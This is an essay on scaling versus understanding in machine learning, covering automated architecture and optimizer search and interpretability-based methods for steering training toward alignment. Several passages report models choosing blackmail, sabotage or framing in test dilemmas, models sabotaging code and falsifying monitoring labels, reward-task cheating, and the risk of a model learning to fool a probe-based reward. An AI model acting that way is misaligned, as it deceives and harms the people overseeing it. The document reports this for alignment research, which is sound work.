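Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a separate experiment from September 2026 that went up to $10^{19}$ operations. It compared public training recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, each combined with datasets from different years. Changes to the model and its training raised efficiency 3.7-fold, while better data raised it 12-fold. The experiment scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which may favour carefully filtered data, and data quality may matter less to larger models. But it supports the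 finding that years of changes within the transformer add up to a modest gain in efficiency.

### What is a constant gain worth?

These steady gains don't fit Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then stops helping. A model with RoPE and pre-norm would outperform one without them at any compute budget.

But such gains don't grow with scale either. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training budgets mentioned earlier, the factor of 1.33 between the retro and modern transformers equals about two and a half months of budget growth. The whole 3.7-fold improvement from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 equals about 11 months. By contrast, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by more than half every year as budgets rise, even without new inventions.

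This also means the choice of baseline can make progress look fast or slow. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of training the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Its algorithm seems to improve exponentially when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Someone who wants to know whether a new normalization layer will help should compare it with the best current model, not an old one.

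Efficiency is only part of a change's value. The Dwarkesh Podcast argues that the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, for example by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment would mostly miss this benefit. The argument fits the obstacle view well, although the experiment didn't test it.

### Does Chinchilla count as understanding?

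The Chinchilla result is knowledge about learning, not about grammar or any other subject. Sutton should welcome this kind of knowledge because it helps a general method use more computation. Potts's broad definition of interpretability, which includes informal analysis of how models learn, would probably cover the result.

But it isn't understanding in the stricter sense used here, which requires a measurement inside a network. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data, recorded the final loss, and fitted a curve. They didn't have to find a circuit, inspect an activation or explain why the curve's exponents are 0.34 and 0.28.

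The transformer doesn't fit the stricter definition well either. Its designers wanted training to run in parallel and information to pass easily between distant words. These goals came from thinking about the architecture, not from reverse-engineering a trained network. So the two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction are evidence for careful reasoning and measurement, not for interpretability. They don't support blind scaling either, because someone who kept scaling LSTMs or following Kaplan's rule would have fallen further behind every year.

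### A large-scale experiment that could decide

None of these studies compares designs by how they were discovered. A better experiment would start with a plain 2019 transformer and test two groups of changes. One group would contain changes that came from measurements inside networks, such as the learned sink term and learned rotation speeds for RoPE. The other would contain changes found by trial or automated search, such as ReLU² and the output gate. Independent judges should sort the changes before training begins, using dated evidence of how each one arose.

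The researchers would then train models with neither group, each group alone, and both. They would use four budgets, each ten times the last, with the largest used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Each recipe would need ten tuning runs at each of the three smaller budgets and three runs at the largest. At Allen-Zhu's estimate of $100,000 for a run of that size, the 12 largest runs would cost $1.2 million. The tuning runs would add about $450,000.

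If scale overtakes understanding, the first group's compute-equivalent gain should fall towards 1 as budgets grow. If understanding gives lasting improvements, the gain should stay constant or grow, even in runs where the plain model trains smoothly. If the obstacle view is right, the gain should be large in runs where attention scores explode or activations saturate, and close to 1 in other runs. To test this, the researchers would have to record these faults in every run.

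The models with both groups of changes would show how much the two kinds overlap. If they did no better than the models with only the stronger group, the changes found by trial and error and those found through analysis would mostly be fixing the same problems.

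## Can automated search replace human understanding?

Automated search hasn't replaced human understanding so far. It has found useful changes to transformers and optimizers, but the successful searches started from designs that people had already built, and people often had to sort the useful changes from the useless ones. In newer systems, AI agents do much of the sorting. Agents that remember why their earlier ideas failed seem to do better than agents that don't, so analysis still helps even when AI agents do it.

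On a strict reading, the bitter lesson predicts that search should also overtake human knowledge in the design of learning systems, as it did in chess. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) argues that with autonomous research agents, the pace of discovery depends on available compute and no longer on how much human researchers can do.

### How architecture search works

An architecture search needs a set of allowed designs (the search space), a rule for choosing what to try next, and a way to score each design. In evolutionary search, the program keeps a population of designs, copies a good one, changes the copy at random, trains it briefly and scores it. The copy then replaces the oldest design in the population.

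Automated search takes a lot of compute because scoring each design requires training a network. Training 25,000 designs for one day each on a single chip would take 68 years. Researchers therefore score small models after short training runs, and risk choosing designs that work only in small, briefly trained models.

Early searches also relied on spaces that people had defined by hand. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) points out that many of these spaces were so biased that even random search did well. In such cases, the good results came mostly from people's choice of options rather than from the search.

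### Primer

The Evolved Transformer, which So had previously worked on, fell behind the plain transformer at larger sizes. For Primer, the team searched a much more open space of programs built from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention wasn't one of these operations, but a program could construct it from them.

In this search space, 78% of random programs as long as a transformer's couldn't train for more than five minutes because of numerical instability. The search therefore began with copies of the transformer. It tested about 25,000 candidates with roughly 35 million parameters each, and stopped weak ones early. At an average of 1.1 hours per candidate, the search would take about three years on one chip.

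The winning program contained many changes, and some did nothing, such as multiplying certain activations by −1.12. Sharing weights between queries and keys generally hurt. Wider feed-forward layers helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. After testing the changes separately, So and colleagues recommended only two:

- The feed-forward function becomes $\max(0,x)^2$, known as squared ReLU or ReLU².
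- A short convolution mixes each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it.

At 537 million parameters, Primer matched the original T5 model with 4.2 times less compute. But much of that gain came from comparing it with an old baseline. Against a transformer with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, Primer needed 1.2 times less compute to reach a perplexity of 13.25 and 2.0 times less to reach 12.69. The gain grew because both models had a fixed size and were approaching their limits. When the researchers chose the best model size for each compute budget, the gain stayed roughly constant.

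Both changes have lasted in some form. ReLU² helped in Zhao and colleagues' test, and Allen-Zhu's Canon layers also improve transformers by mixing neighbouring tokens. Primer's search found that such mixing helps, and the paper came out a few months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which help explain why.

### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for an optimizer by evolving programs, starting from AdamW. The programs could combine 45 mathematical functions. Starting from scratch didn't work, as the best of more than 2 million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

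Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 90% duplicated the behaviour of earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. Together the searches used about 3,000 chip-days. The raw winner contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that contributed nothing, and the researchers removed them by hand. What remained was Lion:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\text{sign}(\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t)+\lambda w_t\big),\qquad m_t=\beta_2m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t,$$

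with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory. Earlier optimizers had used the sign too, but with a different momentum rule.

The search often overfitted its small test tasks. Scores on those tasks kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger fell. This began early in half of 50 runs. To counter it, the team retested promising programs on larger and larger tasks.

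Lion's gains were largest for images, where it cut pretraining compute by up to a factor of five. On two small text datasets, it trained models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But on a much larger text dataset, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, its perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, an Adam-like optimizer, though its average scores on language tasks were 0.4 to 1 point higher.

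Google used Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search ads. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Lion's abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes a smoother version. A later evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced sign-based updates, so the original result probably wasn't due to chance.

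For language models, though, people have since found better optimizers than Lion. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers that treat each weight separately, as Lion does, generally perform worse than Muon and SOAP. On the example matrix used earlier to explain Muon, Lion's first update would be all ones, like Adam's, and would erase the weak direction. Lion's search space included linear algebra operations, but the search produced a rule that treats each weight separately. Muon's designers did better by inspecting updates and using existing theory.

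### Language models propose the changes

The search that discovered Lion changed programs at random, so it wasted most of its attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write the changes. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and code that scores the results. The system picks earlier programs from a database, has the model modify them, runs the new versions and saves the best. Human knowledge influences every proposal through the language model, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as a mutation operator with domain knowledge.

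People also have to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and objectives that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes. AlphaEvolve found designs on its own that were similar to one the researchers already had, but between runs the researchers had to work out why results on new data were worse than the score it was optimizing.

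*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", describes agents that tried to improve DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. They ran 1,773 experiments with 20-million-parameter models, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, kept 105, and trained five at 1.3 billion.

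The best of the five raised average accuracy on 14 tasks by 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2. This average is weak evidence, since Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the same comparison despite its lower perplexity, mostly because it lost 6.6 points on a single task. Perplexity is better evidence for the claim. On Wikipedia text, it was 15.77 for the best design, 16.66 for Mamba2 and 17.00 for DeltaNet. But the five designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory, so the gain would be smaller at equal training time and memory.

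Xu and colleagues also found that the number of kept designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But a design could count as a discovery without beating the system's own best one, so a system that kept varying a few good ideas would show much the same growth.

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to test models with a few million parameters. The search produced 14 architectures, which outperformed Llama 3.2 at 1 billion parameters. They also beat designs from an earlier search framework, which *Composer* (Acun, 2026) had scaled up to 8 billion parameters.

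### Are the agents only tuning settings?

Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for a few minutes, and kept the edit if the result improved. In two days the agent ran 700 of these trials and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Training budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate used earlier, would provide the same gain in about four weeks.

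Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, 2026) tested whether this requires a language model. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's program, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, and gave each method 24 hours on one chip, with three repeats. Lower bits per byte means better prediction.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
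|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.987 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.977 |
| TPE, a standard tuning method | 14 settings | 0.977 |
| Another standard method, with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.974 |

A statistical method that used no knowledge of transformers did as well as the agent, and a standard method combined with a language model did best. The agent's freedom to redesign the model therefore added little on this task.

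A test with a wider range of goals gave a different result. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) set nine goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory while reaching a required quality. Each search could run 100 ten-minute experiments. For the parameter goal, agents using Claude Opus 5 reduced a model from 50.3 million parameters to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. TPE, which could only change preset numbers, reached 26.4 million and came last overall. The agents could change the architecture, for example by applying one block repeatedly with the same weights.

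The team then gave a new search the discoveries from all nine goals and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original model with equal compute. That is a large improvement, although the models were tiny.

### Does it help to analyse failures?

The most direct evidence comes from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen GPT-6 Astra agents, each with a different scientific background, tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2. After each attempt, the agent wrote down what the result supported and what remained unclear. The team evaluated 63 designs.

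The winning design, CFDN, extends Gated DeltaNet-2's matrix memory with a vector that gives every query the same information. When the memory predicts a value wrongly, CFDN corrects the vector first and then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. An earlier version used the opposite order, which improved text prediction but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent used that result to reconsider which part should learn first, and reversed the order.

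The researchers then repeated the search with parts of the system removed. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on the combined measure of improvement. The best score was 0.56 when agents lost their private histories and notes between attempts, and 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds. Both teams could still read the shared results and lessons. This suggests that agents benefit from remembering their own reasoning, but the researchers reported only one search for each version, so luck could explain some of the difference.

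CFDN also gained less on some measures at a larger scale. At each size, the two models had the same training compute.

| Test | 150M: baseline | 150M: CFDN | 1.3B: baseline | 1.3B: CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense accuracy (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Artificial retrieval (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The drop in loss on Wikipedia text shrank from 0.032 to 0.019 nats, and the retrieval gain from 4 points to 0.4. Common-sense accuracy improved only in the larger model.

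Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues' system, which has an agent dedicated to analysing results, lowered training loss by 6.4% in 120 attempts. OpenEvolve, a general evolutionary system using the same language model, lowered it by 0.9%. But 37% of the first system's attempts produced usable designs, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, so better code checking may explain much of the gap. In the nine-goal benchmark, a simple agent that made one change at a time came second with both language models tested, ahead of several elaborate systems. It also had access to its whole history, including its failures.

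An agent's working rules can also limit its progress. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on image models. The agent kept only changes that helped immediately, so it never accepted a temporary loss to reach a better design. One early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on one dataset. Progress later stalled, then recovered after people gave the agent access to research papers and made other changes.

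All of these agents worked mainly from test results. The company doubleAI built an agent that also reads the network's activations during training. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes how the agent looks for things the network is failing to learn, then writes small programs and inserts them as new layers. On a set of classical algorithms, this raised accuracy from 33% to 79% for problem sizes missing from the training data. Ordinary training for twice as long didn't fix the problem. This is search guided by interpretability, though the results are early. The method may also bring back what Sutton warned against, since a layer that carries out part of a known algorithm contains domain knowledge even if an AI wrote it.

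### Analysis can make search cheaper

Defenders of understanding can reply that analysis narrows down what is worth trying. Suppose each experiment costs $c$ and finds an improvement with probability $p$, so an improvement costs $c/p$ on average. If analysis multiplies the success rate by $k$, it is worth paying for as long as its cost per improvement, $A$, satisfies

$$A<\frac cp\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

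Karpathy's agent found an improvement about once in 35 experiments. Doubling that rate would save 17.5 experiments per improvement. That would be about an hour and a half of computing if each experiment takes five minutes, but $1.75 million if each costs $100,000, as Allen-Zhu's largest runs do.

Analysis is therefore most valuable where experiments take a lot of compute. Small experiments take less, but they gave misleading results in the searches behind both Primer and Lion. The more recent searches also needed far fewer candidates.

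| Search | Candidates tested | Kept | Largest language model pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer, 2021 | About 25,000 | 1 | 1.9B |
| Lion, 2023 | 20,000–30,000 per search | 1 | 7.5B |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | 1,773 | 105 | 1.3B |
| CFDN, 2026 | 63 | 1 | 1.3B |

These searches had different goals, so their numbers can't be compared fairly. Still, a language model that has read the literature can skip many bad ideas. Some researchers use this ability deliberately. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the starting network and the search space, and a conventional algorithm does the rest. The teams behind the last two systems in the table ran their own tests, while Zhao and colleagues tested ReLU² independently.

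A good experiment would give the same agent the same training budget but different information:

- final scores only
- scores, loss curves and a breakdown of errors
- all of these, plus activations, gradients and attention patterns
- the same kinds of information, but with internal measurements from an unrelated network

The last version would show whether agents benefit from the measurements themselves or only from having more to think about. Under the nine-goal benchmark's limit of 100 ten-minute experiments per search, running ten searches for every version would take about 670 chip-hours in total for one goal. The researchers should count the compute used for the measurements, vary the number of experiments allowed, and retrain the winning designs at several larger training budgets. If search can replace analysis, agents that see only scores should catch up as they get more experiments.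 If analysis narrows the search, agents with real measurements should still need fewer experiments to reach the same result.

### Do the agents produce understanding?

Agents now write explanations for their designs, but a good design can come with a wrong explanation, as batch normalization did. Predictions are a better test of understanding. Liu and An's agents had to state in advance which result would count against their idea, so researchers could check how often the agents were right and whether they predicted better than a simple guess based on past scores.

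There is some evidence that agents check ideas better than they invent them. In a 12-week experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies. Maier concludes that they checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace the ideas in their 105 kept designs. It attributed 48.6% to human papers and 44.8% to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and judged 6.6% to be original. These successful designs relied more on analysis than the others, where it accounted for 37.7% of the ideas.

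An agent's explanation could be correct but useless to people. Researchers could test its usefulness by giving it to engineers who haven't seen the experiments and asking them to predict which of several new designs will work. If the explanation improves their predictions, the agent has added to human understanding.

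## Can knowledge of model internals steer training towards alignment?

Using knowledge of model internals to steer training can weaken some unwanted traits, and researchers have tried it on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But training methods that don't use this knowledge often work just as well, and Anthropic already uses some of them on its production models. Comparing the two approaches is harder than comparing normalization layers or optimizers, because researchers don't trust any measure of alignment as much as they trust loss.

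### Why loss is easier to trust than an alignment score

Researchers can easily measure loss on new text, and the result doesn't depend on why an inventor expected a change to work. Batch normalization remained in use although its original explanation was wrong, and researchers would reject a layer that raises the loss even if the explanation for it were convincing.

Alignment is about how a model behaves in every situation, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks and with audits in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another. Anthropic describes these evaluations as proxies and notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al.) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so AIs doing it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety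 assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI's expert testers said a GPT-4o update felt "off" before its release, but its sycophancy became clear only when users complained.

Averages are also less useful for alignment. A few terrible predictions hardly change a model's average loss, but a few terrible actions could matter more than everything else it does. If a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that a test of $n$ conversations misses the failure is

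$$(1-p)^n .$$

A test of 500 conversations has a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a failure, and they would all have to resemble real use.

So a wrong theory of alignment can go undetected longer than a wrong theory of normalization. If a method raises the alignment score for a bad reason, there may be no better score to check it against.

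### The pirate example

Goodfire illustrates its intentional design programme with a model that learns from arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Goodfire broke the gradient down into sparse autoencoder features to see which concepts training on the text would strengthen. Besides maths and pirate speech, the concepts included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

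The obvious fix is to find the direction $u$ that represents pirate speech and remove it from the gradient $g$:

$$g'=g-(g\cdot u)\,u .$$

A toy model shows why Goodfire expects this to fail. Suppose the network can produce pirate speech through two directions, in amounts $a$ and $b$, and the training text calls for a total of 1. The loss is

$$(1-a-b)^2 .$$

If $a$ and $b$ start at zero, ordinary training ends with $a=b=0.5$. If we block changes to $a$, training on the text still rewards pirate speech, so $b$ grows to 1 and the model talks like a pirate as much as before.

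This is why Goodfire tries not to work against gradient descent. It is better to remove the training pressure to learn the trait. If something outside the trained weights supplies an amount $c$ of pirate speech during training, the loss becomes $(1-c-a-b)^2$. With $c=1$, the weights don't need to learn any pirate speech, so the trait disappears when we remove the outside supply.

Goodfire acknowledges that this problem has ordinary solutions, such as writing new maths answers without pirate speech. It hopes that working inside the training loop will make extra data unnecessary and let developers choose what a model learns from each example.

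### Persona vectors supply the trait during training

Preventative steering works in this way. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a short description of a trait is enough to extract its vector automatically. The procedure collects activations $h$ from responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

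$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}} .$$

It does this at several layers and keeps the vector $v$ that changes behaviour most. During fine-tuning, engineers replace $h$ with $h+cv$ at the layer $v$ came from, which pushes the model towards the trait. They stop adding the vector once training ends.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without steering, models fine-tuned on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination then showed that trait 89–100% of the time. The table gives the results with the strongest steering they tried, including how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

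| Model | Trait | Trait remaining | HarmBench attacks that worked, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

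The hallucination vector reduced harmful answers far more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this damage. The side effect was beneficial but unintended, and it did not show up in scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which hardly changed.

Safety tests also gave conflicting results. In the 14-billion-parameter model, steering against sycophancy lowered the score for harmful answers from 67% to 61% on one test, but on another it raised the share of unsafe requests the model answered from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the conflict may be noise.

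*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a much better result, a reduction of about 95% in emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, starts misbehaving on unrelated subjects. Tang and colleagues instead used training data that showed the unwanted trait directly. It is probably easier to stop a trait from spreading to other subjects than to stop a model from learning what its training data demonstrate.

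### Removing a concept or confining it

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite of preventative steering. Researchers first find a set of directions that represent the unwanted concept. With perpendicular directions $u_k$ of length 1, they change the activations during training to

$$h'=h-\sum_k (h\cdot u_k)\,u_k .$$

The network can't use these directions while it learns, and no gradient passes through them. In the toy model, this works only when the researchers remove both routes to pirate speech. The method therefore depends on finding every easy way to represent the concept.

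Gradient routing doesn't require anyone to find where a concept is, because it decides in advance where the network should learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use a mask $m$ for each piece of training data:

$$h'=m\,h+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(h),$$

where stop() keeps the value but blocks the gradient. The output is the same whatever the mask, but wherever $m=0$ the data can't change the weights that produced $h$. To remove a capability, they send its training signal to a chosen part of the network and later delete that part.

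Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" ended up there too, although no one had routed them. They call this absorption. Once a region contains useful features, the network uses them for related text, which reduces the training pressure to learn them elsewhere. The logic is the same as in preventative steering, except that here the part to be removed learns the trait during training.

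Their largest model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one part of the network and then deleted that part. This damaged the whole model, raising loss on general web text by 1.94 nats. They repaired it with 32 steps of ordinary training, then tested how easily it could relearn virology from two documents. After this retraining, loss was still 0.18 nats higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The deletion weakened the model's virology capability more than the rest of the model, but didn't remove it.

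Gradient routing is most useful when labels are incomplete. Researchers tested it by trying to make a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories forget stories about forests. Leaving the forest stories out of training made them hardest to relearn when all of them were labelled, but gradient routing did better when only some were. However, it made the model worse at other stories, and the results depended heavily on which data and which parts of the network the researchers chose. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* described a related method that puts dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch off.

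### Using a probe as a reward

Goodfire's best-documented result uses a probe to judge the model's answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labels factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not.
2. Probes learn from those labels to find doubtful claims by reading Gemma's activations.
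3. Gemma looks at each doubtful claim again and keeps it, retracts it or corrects it.
4. More probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether the retraction or correction solved the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards Gemma for a high score.

A model trained against a detector may learn to satisfy it without improving. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which reuses the idea to train a model that writes tasks, explains that the reward then depends only on the text, so the model can't raise it by changing the activations that the probe reads. It could still learn to write text that fools the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, but acknowledge that it could happen with more optimization.

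The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction didn't come from changing the model's weights. The trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made it hallucinate less later on, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The full system also generates 32 candidate corrections for each doubtful claim. Even without the training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when it used the same detection probes and inserted corrections.

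Cost is a stronger argument for the method. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. The probes also judged corrections better than Gemma did when prompted to write a score, so its activations contained information that its written scores didn't reflect. Side effects were small. Gemma made as many factual claims as before, and its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

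Still, the probes learned what counts as a hallucination from Gemini's labels, so they would copy its mistakes. They are valuable because they are about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini as the judge, but training them still requires reliable labels. No judge can provide those for some traits, such as deception by a model more capable than the judge.

To partly address the worry that training can spoil detectors, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. It notes that the two sets could still fail together if they share assumptions about how models represent concepts.

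### Teaching reasons without looking inside

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) improved Claude's behaviour by changing only its training data and environments. They worked on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
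|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data used 28 times fewer tokens than the large set of dilemmas, although giving advice in a chat is quite different from acting as an autonomous agent. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

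The results of a broader audit differed from the dilemma scores. Training on similar dilemmas didn't improve behaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. That score was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, because the model misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

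In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of constitutional training lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. However, Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the techniques scale, and don't expect them to stop a model from cheating in training tasks that reward cheating.

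This work did involve a diagnosis. The researchers suspected that Claude treated the dilemmas as science fiction and fell back on what it had learned about AIs before its safety training. Their suspicion was supported by the finding that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Like the Chinchilla result, this is knowledge about learning that they gained without measuring anything inside the network.

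Neither kind of method has solved the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

### Head-to-head results

Inoculation prompting, the closest rival to preventative steering, uses words to elicit the unwanted trait during training. Engineers add an instruction such as "Show malice in your answers" to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) classifies the method as a defence that changes only the data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the method reduced sycophancy, toxicity and cheating on training tasks, and that instructions which elicited the trait more strongly tended to work better.

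*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, along with concept ablation, in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data always showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as writing in French and giving reckless advice. Without the wanted trait, a method that simply prevented learning would look successful.

On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and neither clearly beat the other. Concept ablation did worse, and penalizing drift from the original model did worst. In three experiments, a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech. Steering worked in two of them, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers. Later prompts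 that resembled the training instruction, or even negated it, could bring the trait back.

Riché and colleagues' own method did slightly better than both, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure that it is better overall. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait, keep it attached and fixed during the main training, and then discard it. The method worked in all three of the difficult experiments. This result fits the bitter lesson, because the adapter serves the same purpose as the persona vector, but training produces it without anyone having to locate the trait in the activations.

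*In-Training Defenses* also concludes that a simpler method, mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, is currently best, although persona vectors and a penalty for drifting both cut emergent misalignment by about 95%. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on one dataset and found that mixing in examples of the model describing itself beat inoculation prompting. At the highest proportion tested, these examples made the training set 50% larger.

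There is some evidence that using model internals can add to what data methods achieve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent 1,601 ways to fix alignment failures in small models, and 24% of them used steering. In a case study on sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model, methods limited to imitating chosen answers closed at most 6% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing the model to learn from its own full predictions raised this to 18.7%, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4%. The best unrestricted method steered the model away from sycophancy to make a better teacher, then trained the model to match that teacher. Each figure comes from one search, so the extra gain is suggestive at best.

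The agents also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, where Chen and colleagues allowed them only to create training data. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Adding steering might have closed more of it.

| Method | Uses internals | Largest model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Yes | 70B | Under one GPU-hour to find the vector |
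| Concept ablation | Yes | 70B | Finding all the relevant directions |
| Gradient routing | Yes | 0.7B | Training from the start with labels |
| Probe as reward | Yes | 12B | Labels from a stronger model, about $3,800 for rewards |
| Inoculation prompting | No | Production models | Almost nothing |
| Inoculation adapter | Only to attach the adapter | 70B | One extra fine-tuning run |
| Advice, documents and stories | No | Production models | Writing millions of tokens of good text |

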